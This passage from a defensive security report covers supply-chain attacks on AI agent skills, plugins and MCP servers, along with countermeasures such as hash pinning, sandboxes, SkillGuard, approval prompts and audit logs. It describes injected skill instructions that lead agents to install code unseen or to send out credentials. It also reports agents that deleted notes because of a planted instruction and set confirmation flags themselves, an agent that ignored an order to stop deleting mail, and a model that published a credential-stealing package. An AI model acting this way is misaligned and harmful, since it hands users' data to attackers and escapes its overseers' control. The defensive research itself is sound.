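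Pinning the library may not be enough, because a library usually has dependencies of its own. Developers can record the exact version of each dependency in a lock file, and the installer then uses those versions.

Installation can also happen during a session. Pandey and colleagues recorded package managers or other installers in the sandbox runs of 1,105 of their 6,309 skills, though the agent may have started some of them on its own. An approver may never see the code these installers fetch.

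### A test skill that changed through a web page

AIR, a company that sells security products for agent plugins and skills, tested what happens when something outside the package changes. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the test from AIR's report of 22 June 2026 and GitHub records. AIR built a skill called `brand-landingpage`, which offered to design a web page after interviewing the user about their brand. AIR said preparation took less than an hour. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company got the skill into a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram ad.

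The skill contained no malicious code. It told the agent to set up a Google design tool first, to treat the tool's online documentation as authoritative, and to handle the installation without bothering the user. An honest developer might write the same instructions for new software that changes often. But the documentation link led to a site that AIR controlled, and AIR changed the page after the skill passed review.

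Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the skill safe. A scanner that followed the link before the change could have read only what AIR had put there at the time. Scanning later helps a little. Pandey and colleagues note that skillsmp's documentation describes automated scans at installation, which would catch a page that had already changed but not one that changed afterwards.

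According to AIR's own figures, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Hoppe could check the skill's file, the request to add it to the marketplace and the review of that request because all three were public. *Plugin4Shell*, AIR's later report on a different flaw, says the test "seized control" of the agents. The test only collected users' email addresses, so the phrase describes what AIR could have done. The skill's file was still available on GitHub three months after AIR published its results.

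Hoppe argues that anyone who doesn't already know the address of Google's tool has no chance of spotting the false link, but a reviewer can look the address up. However, a reviewer has to do this for every link, and even a genuine site can change hands. It would be safer to reject any skill that has the agent install whatever an outside page recommends. The skill's author could instead copy the page's instructions into the package, where a reviewer can read them and detect any later change.

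### New owners and copied skills

A host fetches a plugin or skill from an address, so it accepts files from whoever controls that address. If the owner of a repository sells it or loses the account to a thief, the listing can look the same as before.

AIR reports that the repositories behind 925 skills were vulnerable to takeover and that 134,000 agents used those skills. Its statement that the skills "were hijacked" could mean either that attackers had taken them over or that AIR had shown how someone could. The 134,000 figure is therefore best read as the number of agents exposed rather than the number of victims.

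An attacker can also attract users to a harmless skill and then make it malicious. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, found such a campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* summarised the findings in August 2026. The attackers published copies of existing skills under similar names. The copies were harmless at first, but once they had enough downloads, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect and send out login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords.

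One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installations. This is a count of installations, not people, and Zenity couldn't establish how many users the attackers had harmed. Some people may have installed a copy while it was harmless and never updated it.

The campaign is another reason not to rely on download counts, which mostly reflect people's experience of earlier versions. Zenity also found hundreds of packages whose names someone had apparently reserved for future attacks. These packages were empty, so a scanner would find nothing wrong with them.

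### Pinning by hash

A reviewer can pin a whole tool to the approved version by recording its hash, a short value computed from a file's contents, because it is practically impossible to make a different file that matches a recorded hash. Git, the system that most developers use to track versions, identifies each saved version, or commit, by a hash. A marketplace can list that hash next to a plugin so that the host fetches only that version. GitHub added a field for this to a pre-release of Copilot CLI, version 1.0.70-0.

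If the host checks the hash properly, a match proves that the installed files are the ones the reviewer saw. A user who had pinned a harmless copy of one of Zenity's skills would have kept that copy. A pin also protects against a new owner who changes the files.

A hash match doesn't establish that the reviewed files were safe, and it doesn't cover anything outside them. `brand-landingpage` would have passed a hash check throughout AIR's test, because its own files didn't need to change. Similarly, if a plugin relies on a remote server, pinning the plugin keeps the server's address the same, but the code on the server can still change.

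### Plugin4Shell

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw in pinning itself, which it named Plugin4Shell. The flaw affected four hosts, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Their users relied on pinning to ensure that a plugin contained the code from the reviewed commit. The hosts requested that commit but didn't check that the installed code came from it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the host install different code and still report the pinned version.

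Even if the marketplace had reviewed and pinned the plugin correctly, users would still have been exposed. Trent (2026) points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically by default. A plugin that had been harmless for months could therefore change without the user doing anything.

According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the remedy is for the host to identify the commit actually on disk after fetching the plugin, compare it with the pin, and stop the installation if they differ. This check has to be in the host. AIR says a marketplace can block one form of the attack by restricting where plugins may come from, but can't restore the guarantee that the installed commit matches the pin.

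Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September.

| Product | Fixed version | Public record from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes don't mention the fix |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | A changelog entry describes verifying plugin commits |
| GitHub Copilot | None found | No relevant changelog entry |
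| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product for most users |

Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE number, the standard identifier for a published vulnerability. The evidence for the Claude Code fix is therefore AIR's report that Anthropic confirmed it on 17 June. The Codex changelog is better evidence because OpenAI wrote it, and it supports AIR's description of the flaw. The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline is a count of agents with the flaw and isn't evidence that anyone attacked them.

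GitHub's documentation told users that changes to a repository's branches couldn't affect a pinned plugin. An administrator who read it would have had no reason to test the pin. A simple test is to compare the installed files with a separate copy of the reviewed version, using software other than the host.

### Hashing tool descriptions

A host has no files to pin for a remote server, but it can hash the tool definitions the server sends. When the user approves the server, the host puts every tool's name, description, input schema and annotations into a fixed order, hashes them and stores the result. It repeats this calculation each time it receives the tool list. If the hash differs, the host withholds the changed tools from the model, shows the user the old and new text, and asks for approval again.

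A matching hash proves that the model is about to read the definitions the user approved. The check would catch the weather server whose developer rewrote the location field to request the user's recent messages. Because the host calculates the hash from the definitions it received, the check would also catch a server that sent poisoned text to only a few users.

The comparison has to include any general instructions the server sends, since the model reads those too. It also shouldn't depend on the server announcing a change, because a dishonest operator could skip the announcement.

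A server's code can change even if its tool descriptions still match the approved ones. For example, a remote version of `postmark-mcp` could start copying users' emails without changing its description. The server's replies can also contain planted instructions, and the host can't compare the replies with an approved version because they differ with every call. Some servers also have good reasons to change their tools often. If users see a new approval request every week, they may approve a harmful change without reading the request.

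### Signatures and build provenance

A publisher can sign a package with a private key, much as a company signs its login to the MCP Registry. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the files and that nobody has altered them since.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer is honest. The developer of `postmark-mcp` wrote the harmful release and could have signed it like any other. The signature on an old version with a known flaw also remains valid, so a host that checks only signatures could accept that version.

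Signatures are more useful after a takeover. A stranger who gains control of a repository but not the signing key can't produce an update that the host will accept. That protection disappears if the signing service accepts the repository's account as proof of identity, because the stranger controls that account too.

An operator could sign MCP tool definitions in the same way. The signature would show that a description came from the holder of the operator's key and that nobody had changed it on the way to the host. But the operator could replace a good description with a poisoned one and sign that too, so the host would still need to compare the new description with the one the user had approved.

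Build provenance is a signed record, made by the service that builds a package, of which source code it used and which steps it ran. If an auditor trusts that service, the record shows that the package came from the source code that reviewers can read. Without such a record, a publisher could show clean code on GitHub and upload something else to npm.

The record does not show whether the source code is safe or which code a remote server is running. An operator can publish a record for one build and run another. Some processors can sign a measurement of the software they have loaded, which would help users check what the server is running. Users would have to trust the processor's maker, and the operator would have to publish enough for an outsider to connect the measurement to the source code.

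The dependency count from Pandey and colleagues covers only whether dependencies are pinned. Their "provenance" check tested whether packages, repositories and accounts existed, so it doesn't show how many authors sign their skills or publish build records.

### Binding an assessment to a version

An attestation is a signed statement about something, such as a package. An assessor could sign one for `sales-report` that gives the hash of version 1.4.0, the tests run, their results and the date. A company could then set its hosts to load a skill only if an assessor it trusts has signed an attestation for the skill's current hash.

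A signed assessment proves who made it and which files it covered. It stops a publisher from using a good result for version 1.4.0 to promote version 1.5.0. The signature doesn't make the result correct, and a signed scan is still weak evidence if the scanner's verdict changes between runs.

The statement should also list what the skill uses outside its own files. For `sales-report`, that means the exact version of the chart library and the address of the reporting service. If the skill referred to a web page, the assessor could record a hash of the page, and the host could refuse to continue if the page changed.

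For a remote server, the assessor can record the tool definitions and the results of test calls on a given date. The server's behaviour can change after that date, so an attestation based on these records needs an early expiry date and repeated tests. Repeated tests can still miss a server that recognises the tester's account and behaves well only for that account. An approver should assume that the server's operator could keep anything the agent sends, and decide on that basis which data the agent may send.

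### Deciding which updates need review

An organisation can't fully review every update, so it can have software compare each new version with the approved one and sort the differences. A rule for `sales-report` might look like this.

| Difference from the approved version | Decision |
|---|---|
| A new version number in the listing, with identical files | Accept automatically |
| Changes only to a licence or changelog that is absent from the installed copy | Accept automatically |
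| Fewer tools in `allowed-tools`, and no other change | Accept automatically |
| New wording in `SKILL.md`, a tool description or an input schema | A person reads the changed lines |
| New code or a new version of a dependency | Scan it, read the changes and repeat the sandbox runs |
| An annotation that makes a tool look safer | Check it against the code, because the host may stop asking the user |
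| A new capability, credential, outside address or hook | Full review |
| A new owner, repository or signing key | Full review, even if the files are identical |

Code changes should not be accepted automatically just because they add no new capability. The `postmark-mcp` package could already send email, and its harmful release only added another recipient. Comparing capabilities would have shown no difference, but a person reading the changed lines would have seen an unfamiliar address.

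Suppose version 1.4.1 of `sales-report` fixes a typo in `SKILL.md` and moves to a newer chart library. A reviewer can read the corrected line in seconds, but the library needs a scan and another set of sandbox runs. Version 1.5.0 then adds an option to email the report, which is a new capability and probably needs a new credential, so it gets a full review. The analyst keeps using the last approved version in the meantime.

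This rule works only if someone compares each update before the host installs it. The administrator therefore has to turn off automatic plugin updates or have the host install from a private copy of the approved files.

The organisation also needs a record of who has installed which version, in case it has to withdraw an approval. After Zenity's report, Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills, but people who had already installed them still had to delete their copies. Deleting the package may not be enough. Trent describes a family of malware, Shai-Hulud, that adds commands to the settings of Claude Code and VS Code, where they can remain after the user removes the package.

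### The cost of waiting

Delaying an update gives others time to discover that it's malicious. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, had published a credential-stealing package on PyPI during a cybersecurity test. The model had continued, believing it was still in a simulation. According to Trent, the package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. A company that installed only packages at least a day old would have avoided it.

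The same wait leaves users with any flaw that the update fixes. Suppose an organisation holds each update for *d* days. Let *m* be the share of updates that are malicious, and *F* the share of those that someone detects within *d* days. Let *v* be the share of updates that fix a serious flaw, and *e* the daily chance that an attacker uses that flaw against the organisation. If a malicious update and an attack on an old flaw would do equal damage, and *e* is small, waiting reduces the risk when:

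*mF* > *ved*

In a hypothetical example, one update in 5,000 is malicious, and 80% of malicious updates are detected within a week. One update in 20 fixes a serious flaw, and each unfixed flaw has a one in 1,000 chance of being attacked each day. Waiting a week to install every update would then prevent 1.6 incidents per 10,000 updates but allow 3.5 attacks on flaws that the updates would have fixed. A blanket delay can therefore do more harm than good even when it catches most malicious updates.

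The result changes if the organisation reviews and installs announced security fixes on the day they appear. If publishers announce four out of five fixes, the wait then leads to only 0.7 incidents per 10,000 updates. The reviewer still has to read the changes, since an attacker could call a malicious update an urgent fix. If the reviewer can't do this the same day, the organisation can disable the tool until the review is finished. Disabling `sales-report` would mean the analyst has to prepare one report by hand.

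The faster route can't help with unannounced fixes, such as the one in Claude Code 2.1.179. Anthropic released that version 93 days before AIR published the flaw, so a company that delayed Claude Code updates by a week or even a month would have had the fix before the flaw was public. A company that had frozen Claude Code at an older version for stability would still have had pins that didn't work.

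## Enforcing approved limits while the agent runs

The approver allowed `sales-report` to read one folder and contact one service. That decision limits the agent only if some component blocks everything else. Registry entries, declarations, approval forms and instructions to the model can't block anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

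### One forbidden request at five enforcement points

An enforcement point is a place where software can refuse an action before it takes effect. Suppose the chart library in `sales-report` contains code that sends the sales figures to `stats.example` on the first day of each month. The tester ran the skill in the sandbox only on other days, so the code was never triggered. On 1 December, the analyst asks for the weekly report.

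| Enforcement point | What it can check | Effect on the request to `stats.example` |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The command the model asks for, `python report.py` | Lets it through, because the command doesn't mention the address |
| Gateway | Whatever traffic has to pass through it | Stops it if the gateway handles all outgoing traffic, but not if it handles only MCP calls |
| Sandbox | The files and connections the script opens | Stops it, because the address isn't on the approved list |
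| Operating system | The user's account and, with extra software, the program sending the data | Lets it through by default, because the analyst's account may use the network |
| Credential scope | What the token permits at the reporting service | Lets it through, because `stats.example` doesn't need the token |

The host has the conversation and the proposed tool call, so it is the natural place to ask the user for approval. It has much less control once a script starts. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, a 2026 benchmark of MCP-style hosts, describes permission checks that don't cover a program's direct use of the operating system. The checks also rely on the software that connects each tool to provide accurate declarations of the access it needs.

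An MCP gateway sits between the host and its servers and can inspect the arguments of each call. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends using one to remove personal data and block secrets. The library's request never reaches this gateway because it isn't an MCP call. An egress proxy, which handles outgoing network traffic in general, could block the request's destination address. But it might miss extra data in a permitted upload. Shen and colleagues point out that network tools for preventing leaks often don't inspect the contents of MCP messages.

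A sandbox can enforce the limits a tool declares. *AgentBound* (2025) runs each MCP server in a container that starts with no privileges. The server's manifest lists the folders, network addresses and environment variables it needs, and once the user consents, the container allows access only to those. The server's code doesn't have to change. But someone has to configure a sandbox for each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

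Permissions based on user accounts are too broad to distinguish one tool from another. *MAP* (2026) adds a narrower check for MCP servers that use databases. It identifies the program sending each query and blocks types of operation the server shouldn't perform. For example, a server meant only to read records can't delete them, even if its database password would allow it. The researchers tested MAP on 123 working servers.

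A narrow credential limits what a thief can do with it. If the library also stole the analyst's token, the thief could add reports but couldn't read or delete any. According to Model Context Protocol, a server can also leave tools off its list if the user's token doesn't permit them, so a delete tool might never appear in the model's context.

None of these enforcement points could stop a remote version of `sales-report` from sending the copy, because the copy would leave from the publisher's own machines.

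### How SkillGuard enforces a manifest

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces permissions for skills from inside the host. Each skill has a manifest, much like an Android app's. Each entry names a capability, such as writing files, and an effect: allow, confirm or deny. An entry can also restrict the capability, for example to a single folder.

The permissions fall into eight groups: storage, code repositories, network, execution, hardware, system settings, secrets, and the agent's own tools and policies. Each permission has a protection level, such as "normal" for fetching a web page or "dangerous" for posting data to one. To test the scheme, two researchers read 1,260 skills from skillsmp and recorded the objects each skill told the agent to act on. The scheme had a category for all but one of the 1,408 objects they found.

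SkillGuard's policy combines a workspace baseline of default permissions for every session, the permissions in the skill's manifest and any others the user has approved. Before each tool call, a hook translates the call into a capability and looks for a matching permission. If that permission is marked "confirm", the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session or deny it. Allowing it for the session keeps the original constraints, so approving writes to one folder doesn't allow writes to the rest of the disk.

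Shell commands need an extra step because a command like `python report.py` could do almost anything. A small agent reads the command and any scripts it uses from the workspace, then lists the capabilities they require. SkillGuard checks that list against the policy and blocks the command if the analysis fails.

In the paper's example, an attacker has added a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents. The backup script posts the document to the attacker's server. The manifest doesn't include posting to the web, so SkillGuard blocks the script before it starts.

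This check gives the host more information than the command alone does, but it is still a language model's prediction. The check also covers only scripts in the workspace, and the chart library would normally be installed elsewhere.

### What SkillGuard stops and what it costs

The researchers tested SkillGuard on 50 skills from SkillInject, a public collection that pairs safe skills with versions containing planted attacks. Each skill had one attack disguised as part of its normal work and one inserted without disguise. Three coding agents ran the skills with and without SkillGuard, and a language model judged the results. In place of users, the researchers approved every request for a permission the manifest declared.

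| Agent and model | Disguised attacks that succeeded, without → with SkillGuard | Blunt attacks that succeeded, without → with | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 of 50 | 28 → 18 of 50 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 of 50 | 24 → 7 of 50 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 of 50 | 3 → 2 of 50 | 29 → 29 of 41 |
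| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard prevented about half of the blunt attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and about two fifths of the disguised ones. All the tasks lost under SkillGuard were on Codex, possibly because the manifests left out permissions that Codex needed. Token use rose by 24.7% on average. Codex took 92% longer because it made new plans after refusals. Claude Code tended to stop after a refusal and finished 43% sooner.

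Many of the attacks that got past SkillGuard used permissions the skill already had. One instructed an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. SkillGuard did not block it because the skill needed permission to send email. Another instructed a document skill to replace politically sensitive words, which required only the usual permission to read and write files.

`sales-report` has the same weakness. It needs permission to post data to the web, so a manifest that doesn't name an address would also allow the request to `stats.example`. Pan and colleagues recommend adding permitted domains to the manifest.

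The test also gave SkillGuard unusually trustworthy manifests, because the researchers wrote them from the safe versions of the skills. This fairly tests what happens when someone tampers with a skill after its manifest has been approved. But an attacker who publishes a new skill can also write its manifest and declare every permission the attack needs. SkillGuard would then allow the attack, unless an approver had questioned those permissions first.

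Pan and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on the protection SkillGuard offers, because real users would deny some suspicious requests. The protection users add would depend on whether they are asked and how carefully they read the prompt.

### Who asks before a destructive call

Either the server or the host can prompt a person to approve a tool call. Yao and colleagues examined both and found that often neither does.

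For the server side, the researchers sampled 1,000 source-code repositories from the official MCP Registry. A program picked out tools that might be destructive, and language models classified 366 of them, 269 as destructive. Two people checked 60 of the tools and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58. The researchers also estimated how many destructive tools the program had missed.

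An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step in the server (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). Another 8.9% have a step that the model can complete by itself, usually by setting a flag such as `confirm=true`. Fewer than 1% require a person to answer whenever the host can pass the question on to them.

A server can use elicitation to send the user a question through the host. Suppose the model calls a tool that deletes old reports. The server returns a request for more input, with a short form for confirming the deletion of 12 reports. The host shows the form, the user accepts, declines or closes it, and the host repeats the call with the answer. MCP Ruby SDK's *Elicitation* explains that before the July 2026 version of MCP, the server instead sent the host a separate request and waited.

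A server can use elicitation to ask the user a question only if the host declares that it supports it. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to handle cases where the host can't process the question, but doesn't specify whether the server should then go ahead or refuse. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that by default use elicitation to ask for confirmation before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 100 of them accept a flag from the model instead, 30 go ahead without confirmation and 38 refuse.

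By default, 32 of 41 popular open-source host applications and toolkits for building agents have no approval step for an ordinary MCP call (16 of the 25 applications and all 16 toolkits). Of those 32, 26 also don't show elicitation requests by default, so a server's request for the user's approval would fail.

Both sides have reasons to leave the approval request to the other. The developer of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, turned off its confirmation step by default, reasoning that hosts already ask about destructive calls. Toolkit makers expect application developers to add approval, and 12 of the 16 toolkits provide a way to do so. A server also can't tell whether the host has already asked. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain human approval, so a server could refuse a call only when nobody had been asked.

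When the researchers paired destructive tools with applications, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval, because both sides so often leave the question to the other. The share falls to 47.5% when seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, are added. Both figures count each application equally, however many people use it, so neither is the share of real calls that run without approval.

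To test whether models would make such calls, the researchers had agents list some notes and delete one. The list contained a planted instruction to delete a second note. Four low-cost models deleted it in 479 of 960 runs, while a fifth model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did in 240 runs. When the server required `confirm=true`, the four models often set the flag themselves, even if the planted instruction hadn't mentioned it, so a confirmation flag is a poor substitute for asking a person.

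### The price of asking every time

Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every application or server changed its default.

| Change | Pairs in which a destructive tool runs unapproved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | The user gets a prompt in 32.5% of pairs with a harmless tool that had looked destructive |
| Every host relays elicitation requests | 56.7% | That share rises to 35.2% |
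| Hosts ask about every tool not annotated read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | That share rises to 82.6% |
| Destructive tools refuse to run without a person's answer | 0% | The server refuses in 71.0% of pairs with a destructive tool |

Relaying elicitation requests makes little difference because so few servers use them. Having the host ask the user works far better, but the 5.4% figure depends on truthful annotations, and the study assumes that servers are honest.

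Yan tested a proxy that has a language model classify each tool from its name, description and input schema instead of using the author's labels. The proxy then applies the user's rules. When a rule blocked one category of action, the proxy missed 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The classification still depends on text the server supplies, and Yan didn't test deliberately misleading descriptions.

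### How people respond to repeated prompts

People tend to pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which researchers call habituation. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

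Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and may have been less careful than usual. Habituation could explain the decline during sessions, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

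Software practitioners report some of the same habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 of them about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People may overstate how careful they are, so the true figures could be worse.

Reducing the number of approval prompts may not make people more careful. In Yan's study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, including seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action and approved 40% of the excessive ones. Another group first set rules to allow, ask about or forbid each kind of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. That group approved 67% of the excessive actions it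 was asked about.

The group with rules had chosen "ask" in 114 of 140 cases, so the rules settled few decisions in advance. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of prompts, because the designs also differed in other ways and Yan recruited some of that group separately. Some of the excessive actions were also fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

Even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge an approval prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Users had let actions run without prompts in 80 of them, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. An analyst asked to approve `python report.py`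 would have the same difficulty, since the prompt shows neither the upload nor `stats.example`.

The 5.4% in Yao and colleagues' calculation measures whether a person gets a prompt, not whether that person makes a good decision. If users did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would approve about six out of seven dangerous calls.

A company can rely less on approval prompts if its sandbox blocks anything that no task should need. It can then save prompts for a few important actions and show what each action will do, such as "Send the weekly report to the reporting service". Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people do consider larger decisions. Plans may also give them more to disagree with.

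### Records for the next audit

When the sandbox blocks the request to `stats.example`, it reveals behaviour that the tester missed. The security team can use that information only if the system records it. MCP recommends that hosts log tool use for audits but doesn't specify what the log should contain. A useful record of the blocked request might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the blocked request | Use in the next audit |
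|---|---|---|
| Tool version | `sales-report` 1.4.0, with hashes of the skill and chart library | Shows which files to examine |
| User's request | Prepare and upload the weekly report | Helps a reviewer judge whether the action was needed |
| Call and arguments | Run `report.py` on the December spreadsheet | Lets a tester repeat the run |
| Attempted effect | Send data to `stats.example` | Identifies the undeclared destination |
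| Policy and decision | Network policy, version 3: refused | Shows which limit worked |
| Approval | None | Shows that no user allowed this destination |
| Time and shared ID | 1 December, with the same ID in the host and sandbox logs | Connects the command to the network request |

The fields resemble those in two recent proposals. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) includes the result of every rule and the version of the policy, while *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) adds hashes of the skills and packages in use. The arguments are essential because, without a destination, a reader of the log couldn't tell an upload to the reporting service from one to `stats.example`. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) criticises a draft internet standard for leaving such details out of its minimum requirements.

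An approval record also needs to specify the action it covers. In one of Zhao's invented examples, a chat program logs that a user clicked "confirm" before an agent sent an email. The company's authorisation server has no record of anyone approving the email's recipient and attachment, so the click doesn't prove that the email followed company policy.

The agent's own log isn't enough either, so the sandbox or gateway should keep a separate one. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered an entry, but it can't reveal an action that the agent never logged. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 missing or invented entries. Tamper-evident logs kept by the agent's own software exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. An auditor should check each log for entries missing from the other.

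Researchers disagree about whether to record the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording it, including plans the agent rejected. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves reasoning out because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and some providers may forbid logging it. Records of actions and their effects are usually more useful for checking a tool's permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log would be a valuable target for attackers. The `sales-report` log could store a hash of each report instead of the sales figures.

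The security team can use these records to decide what to test next. A reviewer would trace the blocked request to the chart library, and a tester could repeat the run with the computer's date set to the first of the month. The team could then replace the library or remove the code that sends the data. A refusal can also show that a limit is too tight, for example if the sandbox blocked the company's December filing.

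Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval can reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference. If an analyst has approved 50 uploads in a row, the reviewer should check where those uploads went before removing the approval prompt.

A month with no logged refusals could also mean either that the skill stayed within its limits or that the logging failed. The team can check by sending a harmless test request to a forbidden address from inside the sandbox. The connection should fail, and the refusal should appear in the sandbox's log.
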